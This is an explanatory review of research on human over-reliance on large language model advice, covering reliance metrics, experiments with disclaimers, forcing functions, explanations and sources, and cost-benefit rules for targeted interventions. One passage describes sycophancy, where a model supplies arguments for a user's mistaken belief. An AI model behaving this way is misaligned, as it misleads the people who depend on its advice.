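# Selective and general interventions against over-reliance on large language models

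## What over-reliance is and how experiments measure it

Over-reliance on artificial intelligence (AI) means accepting wrong AI advice or handing an AI a decision it should not make. A programmer over-relies on a chatbot when she merges its code without noticing a security hole. The opposite error, under-reliance, means rejecting correct AI advice. Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and one's own judgement when the AI is wrong. People now routinely get advice from large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers and designers have tried to bring people closer to appropriate reliance with warnings, confidence displays, forced delays and other measures. Some of these accompany every answer, while others appear only when a rule selects an answer, a user or a situation.

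Concern about over-reliance predates LLMs. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) traces it through research on automation, where Parasuraman and Riley (1997) described the misuse and disuse of machines as opposite failures. The paper defines over-reliance to include unwise delegation as well as accepting wrong output. Experiments mostly measure whether people accept wrong output, probably because it is easier to mark an answer right or wrong than to settle which decisions people should make themselves.

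### Reliance is behaviour, trust is an attitude

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, treat reliance as an observable action. They adopt a definition of trust as an attitude, the expectation that someone or something will help one reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain. Either can occur without the other. A client may distrust her bank adviser but follow his advice because it seems her best option, or trust him in general but reject a particular recommendation. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, conclude that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, since time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect whether people rely on advice.

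Questionnaires are a poor substitute for observing behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' self-reported reliance on an AI system correlated at 0.425 with their tendency to follow its recommendations, so self-reports accounted for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour. A warning that lowers trust scores may therefore not have changed any decisions.

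### Why language models invite over-reliance

An LLM can write a false statement as fluently and confidently as a true one. Ibrahim and colleagues attribute much of over-reliance to this, because readers take citations, orderly structure and a confident tone as signs of expertise and so mistake polish for reliability. Training is part of the cause, since developers tune models on the judgements of human raters, who often prefer a confident answer whether or not it is correct. The same tuning can strengthen sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, so the model may supply arguments for a user's mistaken belief.

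LLM answers are also long and often only partly correct. Accepting or rejecting a partly correct answer whole is a mistake, but checking it sentence by sentence takes effort. Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu argue in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft synthesis of about 50 papers, that this effort discourages checking and that users instead treat fluency, length and speed as signs of accuracy.

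The range of things an LLM can do can also lead people to over-rely on it. A model that drafts a good letter and explains photosynthesis well looks like a safe source on a tax question too. Ibrahim and colleagues call this an illusion of universal competence, and they cite research in which people who saw a model succeed in one domain struggled to predict where it would fail in another. They argue that better models do not clearly solve the problem, because rarer errors in more convincing text are harder to catch.

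In one clear case of harm from over-reliance, lawyers submitted a court brief with six citations to cases that did not exist. An LLM had generated the citations, and the lawyers did not know the cases were fake. They were working in their own field, and anyone could have checked the citations by looking up the cases.

How often such things happen is much less certain. Ibrahim and colleagues concede that the known harms are often isolated cases, which they attribute partly to a lack of good measures. They also had three language models label 1,339 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found that over-reliance made up a sustained share of the incidents from 2015 to 2025. The count covers all kinds of AI systems and depends on what people chose to report, so it cannot be used to calculate a rate per user or per answer.

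### General and selective interventions

A general intervention applies to every answer and every user. The simplest example is a standing disclaimer in the chat window that urges users to verify what the model has written. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested such a disclaimer on advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o.

A selective intervention applies only to some answers, users or situations, selected by a targeting rule. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a rule based on the AI's confidence. The system explains only its top prediction when confidence is high, but also explains the alternatives when confidence falls below a threshold, so that the user can weigh them. This rule works only as well as the AI is calibrated, meaning how closely its stated confidence matches how often it is right.

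A selective intervention is appealing because it might discourage people from accepting bad advice without discouraging them from accepting good advice. To test this, an experimenter has to know what each person would have decided alone.

### The two-stage experiment

The standard method comes from psychological research on human advice, where a "judge" receives a recommendation from an "advisor" and makes the final decision. The participant answers a question unaided, sees the AI's advice, and then keeps or changes the answer.

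Schemmer and colleagues ran this two-stage experiment with 200 crowd workers, who had to say whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The adviser was a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier that does not converse. It was 86% accurate in general, but the researchers chose sixteen reviews so that it was wrong on half of them, which gave them more chances to see how people responded to bad advice. Bo and colleagues used the same two stages with GPT-4o and 400 online participants. Each person answered two logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated the number of beans in two jars. The researchers generated good and bad advice beforehand and assigned it at random. They paid a bonus for correct answers both before and after the advice.

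The person's first answer, the AI's advice and the person's final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. In four of them, the person and the AI agree from the start. Schemmer and colleagues exclude these and keep only the conflict cases, where the person's first answer differs from the AI's advice. On a yes-or-no question, exactly one of the two is right in a conflict case, and the final answer can be right or wrong, so there are four possible outcomes.

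| First answer | AI advice | What the person does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Switches to the AI's answer | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps the first answer | Incorrect self-reliance (under-reliance) |
| Right | Wrong | Switches to the AI's answer | Over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Keeps the first answer | Correct self-reliance |

Schemmer and colleagues build two ratios from these counts:

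Relative AI reliance = correct AI reliance ÷ (correct AI reliance + incorrect self-reliance)

Relative self-reliance = correct self-reliance ÷ (correct self-reliance + over-reliance)

Relative AI reliance is the share of good corrections that people accept, and relative self-reliance is the share of bad corrections that they reject. A perfect judge would score 1 on both. The rate of over-reliance in conflict cases is 1 minus relative self-reliance.

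In the hotel study, participants who saw only the classifier's advice had a relative AI reliance of about 30% and a relative self-reliance of about 72%. They rejected most of the bad advice but also about seven in ten good corrections, so their main fault was under-reliance. A second group also saw the words that had most influenced the classifier. Its relative AI reliance was higher, at 39%, though the difference was of borderline statistical significance. Average trust on a seven-point scale was nearly the same in the two groups (4.45 and 4.40), so a trust questionnaire alone would have missed the change.

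A simpler measure is the switch rate, the share of conflict cases in which the person adopts the AI's answer. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) calls it the switch fraction. It measures how much people rely on the AI but not whether that reliance is wise.

All of these measures exclude cases where the participant and the AI agree from the start. If a participant thinks a review is fake and the classifier then labels it fake, her final answer is the same whether the advice swayed her or she ignored it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) also excluded such cases when 46 online participants diagnosed fictitious patients with help from a classifier. Including them can badly overstate reliance. Suppose that a person and an AI independently reach the same answer in 80 cases out of 100 and the person never changes her mind. Her final answers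 match the AI's 80% of the time, even though she never relied on it.

Because of this exclusion, the two ratios cannot measure how advice affects people who already agree with it. When a person and an AI make the same mistake, the advice may strengthen the person's false belief without changing their answer. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier evidence that agreement with an AI's conclusion can reduce scrutiny of its reasoning.

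### An invented example

The following figures are invented. A group of people faces 100 conflict cases on yes-or-no questions. The AI is right in 60 of them and the person is right in 40. Without a warning, people switch to the AI's answer in 45 of the 60 cases where it is right and 24 of the 40 where it is wrong. With a standing warning, they switch in 33 of the 60 and 14 of the 40.

| | Without warning | With warning |
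|---|---|---|
| Correct AI reliance | 45 | 33 |
| Incorrect self-reliance | 15 | 27 |
| Over-reliance | 24 | 14 |
| Correct self-reliance | 16 | 26 |
| Relative AI reliance | 75% | 55% |
| Relative self-reliance | 40% | 65% |
| Switch rate | 69% | 47% |
| Correct final answers | 61 | 59 |

The warning reduced over-reliance from 60% to 35% of the cases in which the AI was wrong. It also reduced the number of correct answers from 61 to 59, because it prevented ten switches to wrong answers and twelve switches to right ones. Accepting all of the AI's advice would have produced 60 correct answers, one more than people got with the warning.

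Oddly enough, the warned group was slightly better at telling good advice from bad. Without the warning, people switched 15 percentage points more often when the AI was right than when it was wrong (75% against 60%). With it the gap was 20 points (55% against 35%). Schoeffer and colleagues supply the arithmetic that reconciles this with the lower score. If the AI is right in a share p of cases, and a person accepts a share A of its advice with no ability to tell good from bad, her expected accuracy is

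A × p + (1 − A) × (1 − p)

They derived it for yes-or-no decisions in which the person sees the advice from the start, but it also applies to conflict cases if "accept" means "switch". With p at 60%, switching indiscriminately in 69% of cases gives 53.8 correct answers, and switching in 47% gives 49.4. The actual scores of 61 and 59 are 7.2 and 9.6 higher. Switching less often therefore lowered the score by 4.4 correct answers, and better discrimination raised it by only 2.4.

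The warning's effect on accuracy therefore depends as much on how often the AI is right when it and the person disagree as on how people react to the warning. With the same reactions, the warning would raise accuracy if the AI were right in 55 of the 100 conflict cases instead of 60. Schoeffer and colleagues illustrate the general point with an AI that is right 70% of the time and a person who accepts 70% of its advice. Her final accuracy can be anywhere from 40% to 100%, depending on which advice she accepts.

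Bo and colleagues found a result similar to the invented one among real LLM users. Their interventions reduced over-reliance but generally failed to improve appropriate reliance. Overall gains also need to be checked separately for correct and wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), natural-language explanations of AI advice raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, participants overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that chance could easily explain. The paper warns against reading the overall gain as evidence that explanations help people tell correct advice from incorrect.

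Published rates of over-reliance are also hard to compare because researchers divide by different totals. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies, gives a formula that divides wrong switches by all conflict cases. This lowers over-reliance in the invented example from 24% to 14%, with no change in anyone's behaviour. The review also found that ten of the studies used an older definition, which counts any acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance, even when the person began with the same wrong answer. Passi and colleagues count agreement with correct advice as correct AI reliance even when the user was already right.

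### Where the measures fit language models badly

Participants in a two-stage experiment answer the question themselves before seeing the AI's advice, whereas many chatbot users ask first. Bo and colleagues chose this design deliberately, because crowd workers with no stake in a question may over-rely at artificially high rates if the advice arrives with it. But answering first is itself a friction, a deliberate addition of time, effort or thought before a person gets or accepts an AI answer. Specifically, it is a cognitive forcing function, a friction that makes the person reason before accepting the answer. Even the group that sees no warning has therefore received some treatment. Schoeffer and colleagues add that people may anchor on their first answer and defend it. Both effects should reduce switching to the AI's answer, so over-reliance among people who go straight to the chatbot is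 probably higher than two-stage experiments suggest.

The evidence is narrow in other ways too. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a multi-stage design, 20 relied on lay people or crowd workers, and seven simulated the AI. Most of the research they describe concerns classification, where each item has a known right answer and the participant accepts or rejects a label.

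For numerical answers, a workable substitute is the weight of advice, which is the distance a person moves towards the advice divided by the distance between the advice and her first answer. Someone who guesses 300 beans, reads an estimate of 500 and settles on 400 has a weight of advice of 0.5. Whether inaccurate advice helps depends on the person's first answer. One of the jars in Bo and colleagues' study held 403 chickpeas, and an estimate of 350 would be too low but would still help a person who had guessed 250.

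Over-reliance is harder to measure in conversation and free text. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a user may adopt an LLM's argument but reject its recommendation, or adopt its framing of a problem many turns before making any decision. They propose measuring how much of the model's text remains in the user's final draft, how adoption changes over a conversation, and whether the user opens the sources. For advice about a career or a relationship, which has no answer key, they would check whether the person reached their goal, weeks later if necessary.

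Researchers also disagree about what should count as an error. Passi and colleagues cite Fok and Weld's example of a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. An unsure person is sensible to follow the AI, but if the AI happens to be wrong, outcome-based scoring still counts this as over-reliance. Fok and Weld propose grading the strategy instead, by asking whether the AI could be expected to do better than the person on that kind of task. This suits LLMs in principle, but it requires a fair idea of how good the model is at the task, which is hard to judge because LLMs appear competent at everything. Most studies grade outcomes. Schemmer and colleagues accept that some AI errors follow no detectable pattern, so even a careful user of a good adviser will sometimes over-rely on it.

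## Interventions applied to every answer

A designer who cannot tell in advance which answers are wrong can still apply the same intervention to every answer. The easiest one to add is a permanent disclaimer. Highlighting colours the words where the model's uncertainty was highest, to show readers which ones to check. A hint gives the reasoning but leaves readers to work out the conclusion. Explanations and links to sources give people something to check the answer against. Cognitive forcing functions mostly change when people see the advice, by making them answer first, wait for it or ask for it.

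Most of these measures have reduced over-reliance in at least one experiment. Whether they improve decisions depends on how much good advice people reject along with the bad.

### Cognitive forcing functions

Forcing functions come from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs interrupt a doctor's quick judgement at the moment of decision. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos applied the idea to AI-assisted decisions. Earlier experiments had found that people decided better when they made their own choice before seeing the AI's, and that delaying the advice could help. The paper grouped such measures as forcing functions and compared three of them. They argue that people rarely study each recommendation and instead form a general impression of the AI's competence, which the mere presence of an explanation can improve. If so, a better explanation is of little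 use unless something makes people read it.

The researchers analysed the answers of 199 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. For each picture of a meal, workers had to choose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and then a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour, each from a list of about ten. The simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of meals. In the rest, it proposed replacing an ingredient that was already low in carbohydrates.

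Each worker used two randomly chosen designs. In the two ordinary designs the advice appeared at once, with an explanation of how many carbohydrates each replacement would save and how similar it would taste. One of these also displayed the AI's confidence when it was low. Another design had no AI at all. The remaining three were forcing functions:

- On demand: the advice appeared only if the worker clicked a button.
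- Update: the worker decided alone, then saw the advice and could change the decision.
- Wait: the worker saw a message that the AI was processing the image, and the advice appeared after 30 seconds.

The three forcing functions did not differ significantly from one another, so the main results combine them.

| | No AI | Ordinary advice | Forcing functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: worker followed its choice of ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
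| AI wrong: worker chose the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI wrong: ingredient and replacement both right | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| All meals: worker chose the right ingredient | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| All meals: ingredient and replacement both right | 17% | 35% | 33% |

Forcing functions cut over-reliance on the choice of ingredient from 64% to 48%. They recovered a little under half of the accuracy that people lost by seeing wrong advice, so workers with no AI still did much better on meals where the advice was wrong. For the whole decision, including the replacement, over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be due to chance. These rates count any agreement with wrong advice, because only the update design recorded what people would have chosen alone.

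Across all meals, forcing functions made no significant difference. The AI was wrong in a quarter of the meals, so a gain of 19 percentage points there should have raised the overall score for choosing the ingredient by almost 5 points, but it rose by only 1. This implies that workers did worse when the AI was right, choosing the right ingredient about 67% of the time instead of 72%. This is a rough calculation from rounded and statistically adjusted figures, but it suggests that the forcing functions also made people less likely to follow good advice.

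Buçinca and colleagues report a trade-off between how well a design works and how much people like it. Most of the evidence is correlational. Higher ratings for trust and preference went with worse performance when the AI was wrong. In the direct comparison, workers rated the forcing functions as more complex than ordinary advice (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also rated the forcing functions slightly lower for trust and willingness to use the system often, but those differences were not significant.

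The paper also examined who benefited, using four questions to measure need for cognition, a personality trait that reflects how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing functions raised the share of fully correct decisions from 2% to 11% among people high in this trait. Among people low in it, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. The paper concludes that forcing functions are more helpful to people who already like to think hard. But the groups differed much less in their choice of ingredient, where accuracy rose from 8% to 29% in the high group and from 9% to 26% in the low group. The paper also tested each group separately, and a significant effect in only one group does not establish that the two effects differ.

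Choosing an ingredient from a list is unlike most work that people do with an LLM. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing functions on longer material, using AI-written plans. Many tools now display these lists of steps so that users can check how the AI will do a job. The 214 online participants, from the UK and the USA, each reviewed five pieces of writing work, such as an analysis of product reviews and a tidied version of council minutes. GPT-4o had written a plan and a draft for each one beforehand. Three of the plans contained a deliberate flaw (a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps), which carried over into the draft.

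Participants read the plan and draft, rated how ready the work was before and after a forcing exercise, and then wrote feedback. In the "assumptions" exercise, they picked a step and identified what the AI must have assumed. In the "what-if" exercise, they picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. One group did both exercises, and a control group only clicked a button to proceed. The researchers counted participants as over-reliant if they accepted flawed work in their feedback.

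Over-reliance was lowest with the assumptions exercise and highest with the what-if exercise. This was the only significant difference between any two groups, so no forcing exercise differed significantly from the control. The paper says that the assumptions exercise reduced over-reliance most effectively, but the figures support this only in comparison with the what-if exercise. Participants reported about the same mental load in all four groups. They considered the what-if exercise more helpful, even though it had the worst results.

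A further analysis that adjusts for differences between tasks and participants seems to contradict these findings. In this analysis, the assumptions group had less than half the control group's odds of judging the work accurately (an odds ratio of 0.45), although it had the highest accuracy in the raw figures. The order of the four groups is exactly reversed, and the tasks with planted flaws, which were harder in the raw figures, appear easier. One plausible explanation is that the statistical model predicted mistakes instead of correct judgements, in which case the assumptions exercise did beat the control. As long as the two analyses conflict, the study is weak evidence either way.

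### Disclaimers, highlights and hints

Bo and colleagues tested three lighter measures in their experiment with LSAT questions and jars of beans. They randomly assigned about 100 people to each measure and about 100 to a control group that saw GPT-4o's plain advice. Everyone answered before seeing the advice, so each measure was added to a forcing function.

The disclaimer, the same sentence after every answer, reminded people to verify the information and adapt it to their problem, since the model might not know their full context. The highlighting coloured tokens, the words or word fragments that an LLM produces one at a time. A token turned red if GPT-4o had given it a natural-log probability below −1 (a probability below about 37%), and pink if the log probability was between −1 and −0.5 (about 37% to 61%). The hints left out the answer. For the LSAT questions, GPT-4o argued for an option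 without stating it, and for the jars, the researchers removed the last step of the calculation.

The table gives the share of good and bad advice that people followed in conflict cases. For the jars, any movement towards the advice counts as following it.

| | LSAT: good advice | LSAT: bad advice | Jars: good advice | Jars: bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 66% | 56% | 91% | 85% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 91% | 78% |
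| Highlighting | 52% | 38% | 93% | 77% |
| Hints | 58% | 37% | 67% | 57% |

All three interventions reduced how often people followed bad advice, though not always significantly. Hints had the most consistent effect, with a significant reduction on both tasks. On the jar task, however, they also cut the use of good advice from 91% to 67%, perhaps because people who were content with their own estimate did not finish the sum. Highlighting significantly reduced the use of bad advice on the LSAT questions. On the jar task, the share of good advice that people adopted almost completely fell from 47% to 30% with highlighting.

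Bo and colleagues combine the two rates by dividing the share of good advice followed by the share of bad advice followed. A value of 1 means people follow good and bad advice equally often. On the LSAT questions, the disclaimer raised this ratio from 1.17 to 1.62, the only significant improvement in the experiment. No intervention improved the ratio significantly on the jars, whether the researchers counted any movement towards the advice, movement of more than half the distance, or almost complete adoption as following it.

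The researchers suggest that the disclaimer added just enough friction to interrupt people's habit of accepting the advice, without making it harder to use. That may be right, but the evidence is thin. Three measures and four ways of scoring (one for the LSAT and three for the jars) give twelve comparisons on this ratio, each with a 5% chance of looking significant by luck. The disclaimer's p-value was 0.04, just under the 0.05 threshold.

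No measure significantly changed the final score either. LSAT accuracy rose from 36.0% before the advice to 46.1% after it, averaged over all groups. If people had always chosen the better of the two answers, it would have reached 62.1%. Some of the over-reliance on these questions did not lower the score, because each question had five options and the study counts a switch from one wrong option to another as over-reliance.

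The measures also affected how people felt about their decisions. On the LSAT questions, confidence rose more after a wrong decision about whether to follow the advice than after a right one. The disclaimer group was the only one whose confidence rose significantly less after taking bad advice than after taking good advice. People who saw highlighting rated the advice as less accurate, less helpful and less reassuring than the control group did. The colours may have confused them, because a low token probability means only that the model might have chosen a different word, which could be a harmless synonym, and the researchers did not explain how they had calculated the uncertainty. Hints took the most time. On the jar task, the ratio of time spent on the advice to time spent on the first answer was nearly double the control group's.

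The disclaimer is closest to what chat products already do, and Bo and colleagues applied it to every answer to imitate ChatGPT's. They also cite a classroom study in which a disclaimer reduced students' over-reliance on incorrect LLM guidance. Neither result establishes the effect of ChatGPT's own notice. Participants in Bo and colleagues' experiment saw the disclaimer four times in about ten minutes, but a regular ChatGPT user sees the same notice for months and may stop noticing it.

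### Explanations and sources

LLM products also routinely give reasons for their answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) note that LLMs rarely give an answer alone, and that ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Copilot in Bing increasingly link to sources. They use "explanation" to mean the supporting detail in an answer. This detail describes why the answer is supposed to be correct, which may have little to do with how the model arrived at it.

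The researchers first watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT in June 2024. In 11 cases someone gave a correct answer after ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and in seven of those the person had checked sources. But in four of the 30 cases where people checked sources, they still gave ChatGPT's wrong answer.

The main experiment had 308 participants in the USA. Each answered eight yes-or-no or either-or questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, with one response per question from a fictitious LLM called Theta. The researchers had prepared the responses with ChatGPT and Perplexity to control whether the answer was right, whether it came with an explanation and whether it had three clickable sources. Every participant saw all eight combinations, so Theta was right half the time. The researchers deliberately chose hard questions, each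 of which fewer than half of people had answered correctly in a pilot without AI.

| Share of participants who agreed with the LLM | Answer only | Explanation | Sources | Explanation and sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| LLM wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

Explanations alone raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources alone raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong answers by 10. The 6-point rise was not significant by itself, but the difference between the two effects was. Participants did not give their own answers first, so these are not rates for conflict cases, but the differences between columns still show the effects of explanations and sources.

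People who saw only the LLM's answer agreed with it more often when it was wrong than when it was right. Kim and colleagues attribute this to their choice of questions, for which the wrong answer tended to look more plausible.

The best format depends on how often the model is right. In the experiment, where the LLM was right half the time, people gave the most correct answers with sources alone, 52.6% against 51.5% with both explanations and sources. If people reacted the same way to a better model, the combination would lead to more correct answers than sources alone once the LLM was right more than about 57% of the time. At 90%, people would give 74% correct answers with the combination against 69% with sources alone, so choosing the format with the least over-reliance would lead to worse decisions overall.

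Sources may also help less in everyday use. All of the links in the experiment were real and relevant, and most of the information behind them was accurate, so a reader who opened them under a wrong answer could often discover the mistake. Fake or broken links would not help readers do this, and might make a bad answer look better supported. Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a link. When the LLM was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had sources but didn't click. The links may not account for all of that difference, because careful people may be more likely to click.

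Some explanations did reduce over-reliance, by accident. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. People agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when its explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it did not. The researchers did not assign contradictions at random, so those three questions may have differed from the rest in other ways. The responses were under 180 words, which made the contradictions fairly easy to spot.

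### Why people reject good advice along with bad

Results across the wider literature are just as mixed. In their review of 22 studies, Raees and Papangelis count seven that found a positive influence on appropriate reliance, five a negative influence and six no explicit effect. They list cognitive forcing and second opinions among the methods that helped. Showing the AI's uncertainty had no effect, and neither did explanations that pointed to similar examples or to the features behind a prediction. The review's examples of negative influences include circumstances such as a difficult task, so the five negative results are not necessarily five failed interventions. The counts also don't measure the size of the effects.

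Some of this variation probably arises because measures differ in the information they give people about a particular answer. An identical disclaimer on every answer doesn't show which answers are wrong. It can make people more reluctant to accept advice, including good advice. It improves their judgement only if it gets them to check the answer and the check reveals the mistake. A forced wait has the same limitation. Someone who cannot solve an LSAT question is unlikely to find the flaw in the LLM's argument just because she has to look at it for another 30 seconds.

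Sources are also a general intervention when a product attaches them to every answer, but each answer's sources contain evidence about that answer. This would explain why sources moved agreement in opposite directions for right and wrong answers in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. An LLM's explanation is also specific to the answer, but the model writes it to support the answer whether or not the answer is right. Explanations therefore usually make both right and wrong answers more convincing.

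The cost of rejecting good advice grows as the AI improves. Suppose that an intervention raises people's accuracy by b percentage points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by g points when the AI is right. If the AI is right in a share p of cases, overall accuracy changes by

(1 − p) × b − p × g

In the meal experiment, b was roughly 19 and g roughly 5. The AI was right 75% of the time, and the forcing functions gained about 1 point. If people reacted the same way to an AI that was right 90% of the time, the forcing functions would lose about 2.6 points. The break-even accuracy is about 79%. Friction that improves results with a mediocre AI can therefore easily worsen them with a good one, though these numbers are only an illustration because people might well react differently to a better AI.

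### When a general measure is still the right choice

A selective intervention needs some sign of which answers, users or situations call for it, and sometimes there is no usable sign. The model's confidence may have little to do with whether it is right, or a new product may have no record of where it fails. A targeting rule would then be close to random. It might be worse than no rule, since people could take the absence of a warning to mean that an answer is safe. A general intervention avoids giving that impression, and one that helps people check the answer, such as good sources, seems better than one that only makes them hesitate.

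General friction can also make sense where accepting bad advice is much more harmful than rejecting good advice. In the example with an AI that is right 90% of the time, forcing functions cause 4.5 extra mistakes per 100 decisions by leading people to reject good advice, and prevent 1.9 mistakes when the advice is bad. They are worth using if accepting bad advice does at least 2.4 times as much harm as rejecting good advice. High stakes alone don't justify them, because a doctor who rejects a correct diagnosis from an AI can hurt a patient as badly as one who accepts a wrong diagnosis.

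Education is different because students need to learn as well as get the right answer. Bo and colleagues note that students who rely on an LLM may fail to develop their own skills. A student who copies a correct solution has skipped work she was supposed to do herself, so it can be reasonable to make everyone try the problem first, even if the model is nearly always right.

An organisation may need to treat people equally. An employer might not want software to decide that some staff are careless and slow them down while their colleagues work freely. A rule that applies to everyone is also easier to explain and defend. But if Buçinca and colleagues are right about need for cognition, forcing everyone to stop and think will most help the people who were already most willing to do so.

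## Deciding whether targeting is worth it

The designer of a selective intervention has to choose an action and a targeting rule that determines when to take it. The action may be to withhold the AI's answer, add friction, warn the user or argue the other side, for example by having the model make the best case against its own recommendation. The two choices depend on each other, since weak evidence of a mistake may justify a mild warning but not withholding the answer.

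### Switching the AI off or discouraging its use

Bhatt and Sargeant (2024), in *When Should Algorithms Resign?*, propose that organisations decide in advance which decisions people should make without AI help, and build those limits into the AI systems they use. They call this algorithmic resignation, and it gives organisations an alternative to using AI for everything or banning it.

Bhatt and Sargeant sort the criteria for resignation into three groups. The first, system performance, concerns whether the AI is likely to be right. Warning signs include a case unlike anything in its training data or a very uncertain prediction. The second, user expertise, concerns how well a particular person would do without help. A junior doctor may gain more from AI advice than a senior one, but they add that an experienced doctor might need a nudge to look at the advice, to counter overconfidence. The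 third, sociotechnical information, covers an organisation's norms, professional rules and the law, which may rule out AI help with a task however accurate the AI is.

Withholding restricts the user more than nudging does. If the system withholds its answer, she cannot accept it, even if the AI was right and she would have recognised that, though she may open another chatbot. If the system instead flags its uncertainty and suggests a manual review, she can still do as she likes. Friction falls in between, because she can have the answer if she spends the time. Bhatt and Sargeant recommend nudging where withholding would be too strong or would treat some staff unfairly. They use the terms somewhat inconsistently, first counting disclaimers as a soft form of resignation and later presenting nudging as an alternative to resignation.

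The paper is a governance proposal with no experiment. It gives organisations sensible things to consider, but not the arithmetic they need to weigh them against each other.

### The cost-benefit rule

Let q be the chance that a piece of advice is wrong, given whatever the system can observe about the case. As with general interventions, the gain from rejecting wrong advice has to outweigh the loss from rejecting right advice, but the rule should also count the time and attention that an interruption costs. It is worth intervening when

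q × F(wrong) × C(wrong) > (1 − q) × F(right) × C(right) + k

F(wrong) is the fall in acceptance of wrong advice, and C(wrong) is the cost of accepting it. F(right) is the fall in acceptance of right advice, and C(right) is the cost of rejecting it. The cost of interrupting is k. Solving for q gives a threshold:

q > (F(right) × C(right) + k) ÷ (F(wrong) × C(wrong) + F(right) × C(right))

The break-even formula for general interventions is a special case in which both errors are equally harmful and interruptions do no harm. When interruptions do some harm, some interventions are never worth using. If k is as large as F(wrong) × C(wrong), the threshold reaches 1, so the intervention has no net benefit even when the advice is certainly wrong.

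In an invented example, the AI is wrong in 150 of 1,000 conflict cases, and exactly one side is right in each. The intervention lowers acceptance of wrong advice by 20 percentage points and of right advice by 10. An error of either kind counts as a loss of 1, and an interruption as a loss of 0.02. The threshold probability of AI error, above which intervening is worthwhile, is (0.10 + 0.02) ÷ (0.20 + 0.10), or 0.4.

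The table compares intervening in every case with intervening only when a detector flags the advice as wrong. The detector catches 60% of the wrong advice and mistakenly flags either 10% or 25% of the correct advice.

| | Every case | Detector, 10% false flags | Detector, 25% false flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interruptions when the advice is wrong | 150 | 90 | 90 |
| Interruptions when the advice is right | 850 | 85 | 212.5 |
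| Share of interruptions with wrong advice | 15% | 51% | 30% |
| Gain from rejecting wrong advice | 30 | 18 | 18 |
| Loss from rejecting right advice | 85 | 8.5 | 21.25 |
| Cost of interruptions | 20 | 3.5 | 6.05 |
| Net benefit | −75 | +6 | −9.3 |

Intervening everywhere does a lot of harm, because the advice is wrong in only 15% of cases and intervening helps on balance only when that share is above 40%. Among the cases the better detector flags, the advice is wrong 51% of the time, which is enough for a small gain. The worse detector catches just as many errors but does more harm than good because it flags more right answers. Right answers outnumber wrong ones by almost six to one, so even a modest rate of false flags leads to many needless warnings. A detector that catches as many errors as these two breaks even when it flags about 16% of right answers.

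Even the gain of 6 is optimistic, because a real system usually does not know what the user would have answered alone and so cannot restrict itself to conflict cases. Suppose there are another 3,000 cases in which the person and the AI are both right, and the detector flags 10% of these too. The 300 extra interruptions cost 6 and cancel the whole gain, even if they never change anyone's answer. (Flagging mistakes that the person and the AI share might win some of it back.)

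### Matching the measure to the evidence

Thresholds for deciding when to intervene are older than LLMs. Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, used one in LookOut, a program that read a user's email and offered to make appointments. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule an appointment. Horvitz assigned a value to each of four outcomes, depending on whether the user wanted help and whether the program acted. Acting had a higher expected value than doing nothing when the probability was above the threshold. Bothering someone who did not want help lowered the value of acting and raised the threshold.

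LookOut could also ask the user before acting. It opened the calendar or drafted the appointment when its confidence was high, asked first when its confidence was lower, and did nothing when its confidence was too low to justify even a question.

Interventions against over-reliance can be graded in the same way. Suppose that without any intervention people would accept 60% of wrong advice and 75% of right advice. Withholding the advice cuts both figures to zero. If each error still counts as a loss of 1 and withholding adds a loss of 0.02 per case, withholding beats doing nothing once the chance that the advice is wrong exceeds 57%. On these figures, the system should leave the advice alone when that chance is below 40%, use the milder intervention from the worked example between 40% and about 62%, and withhold the advice above that. The numbers depend on the assumptions, but a drastic measure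 will generally need stronger evidence that the advice is wrong, because it also blocks all the good advice.

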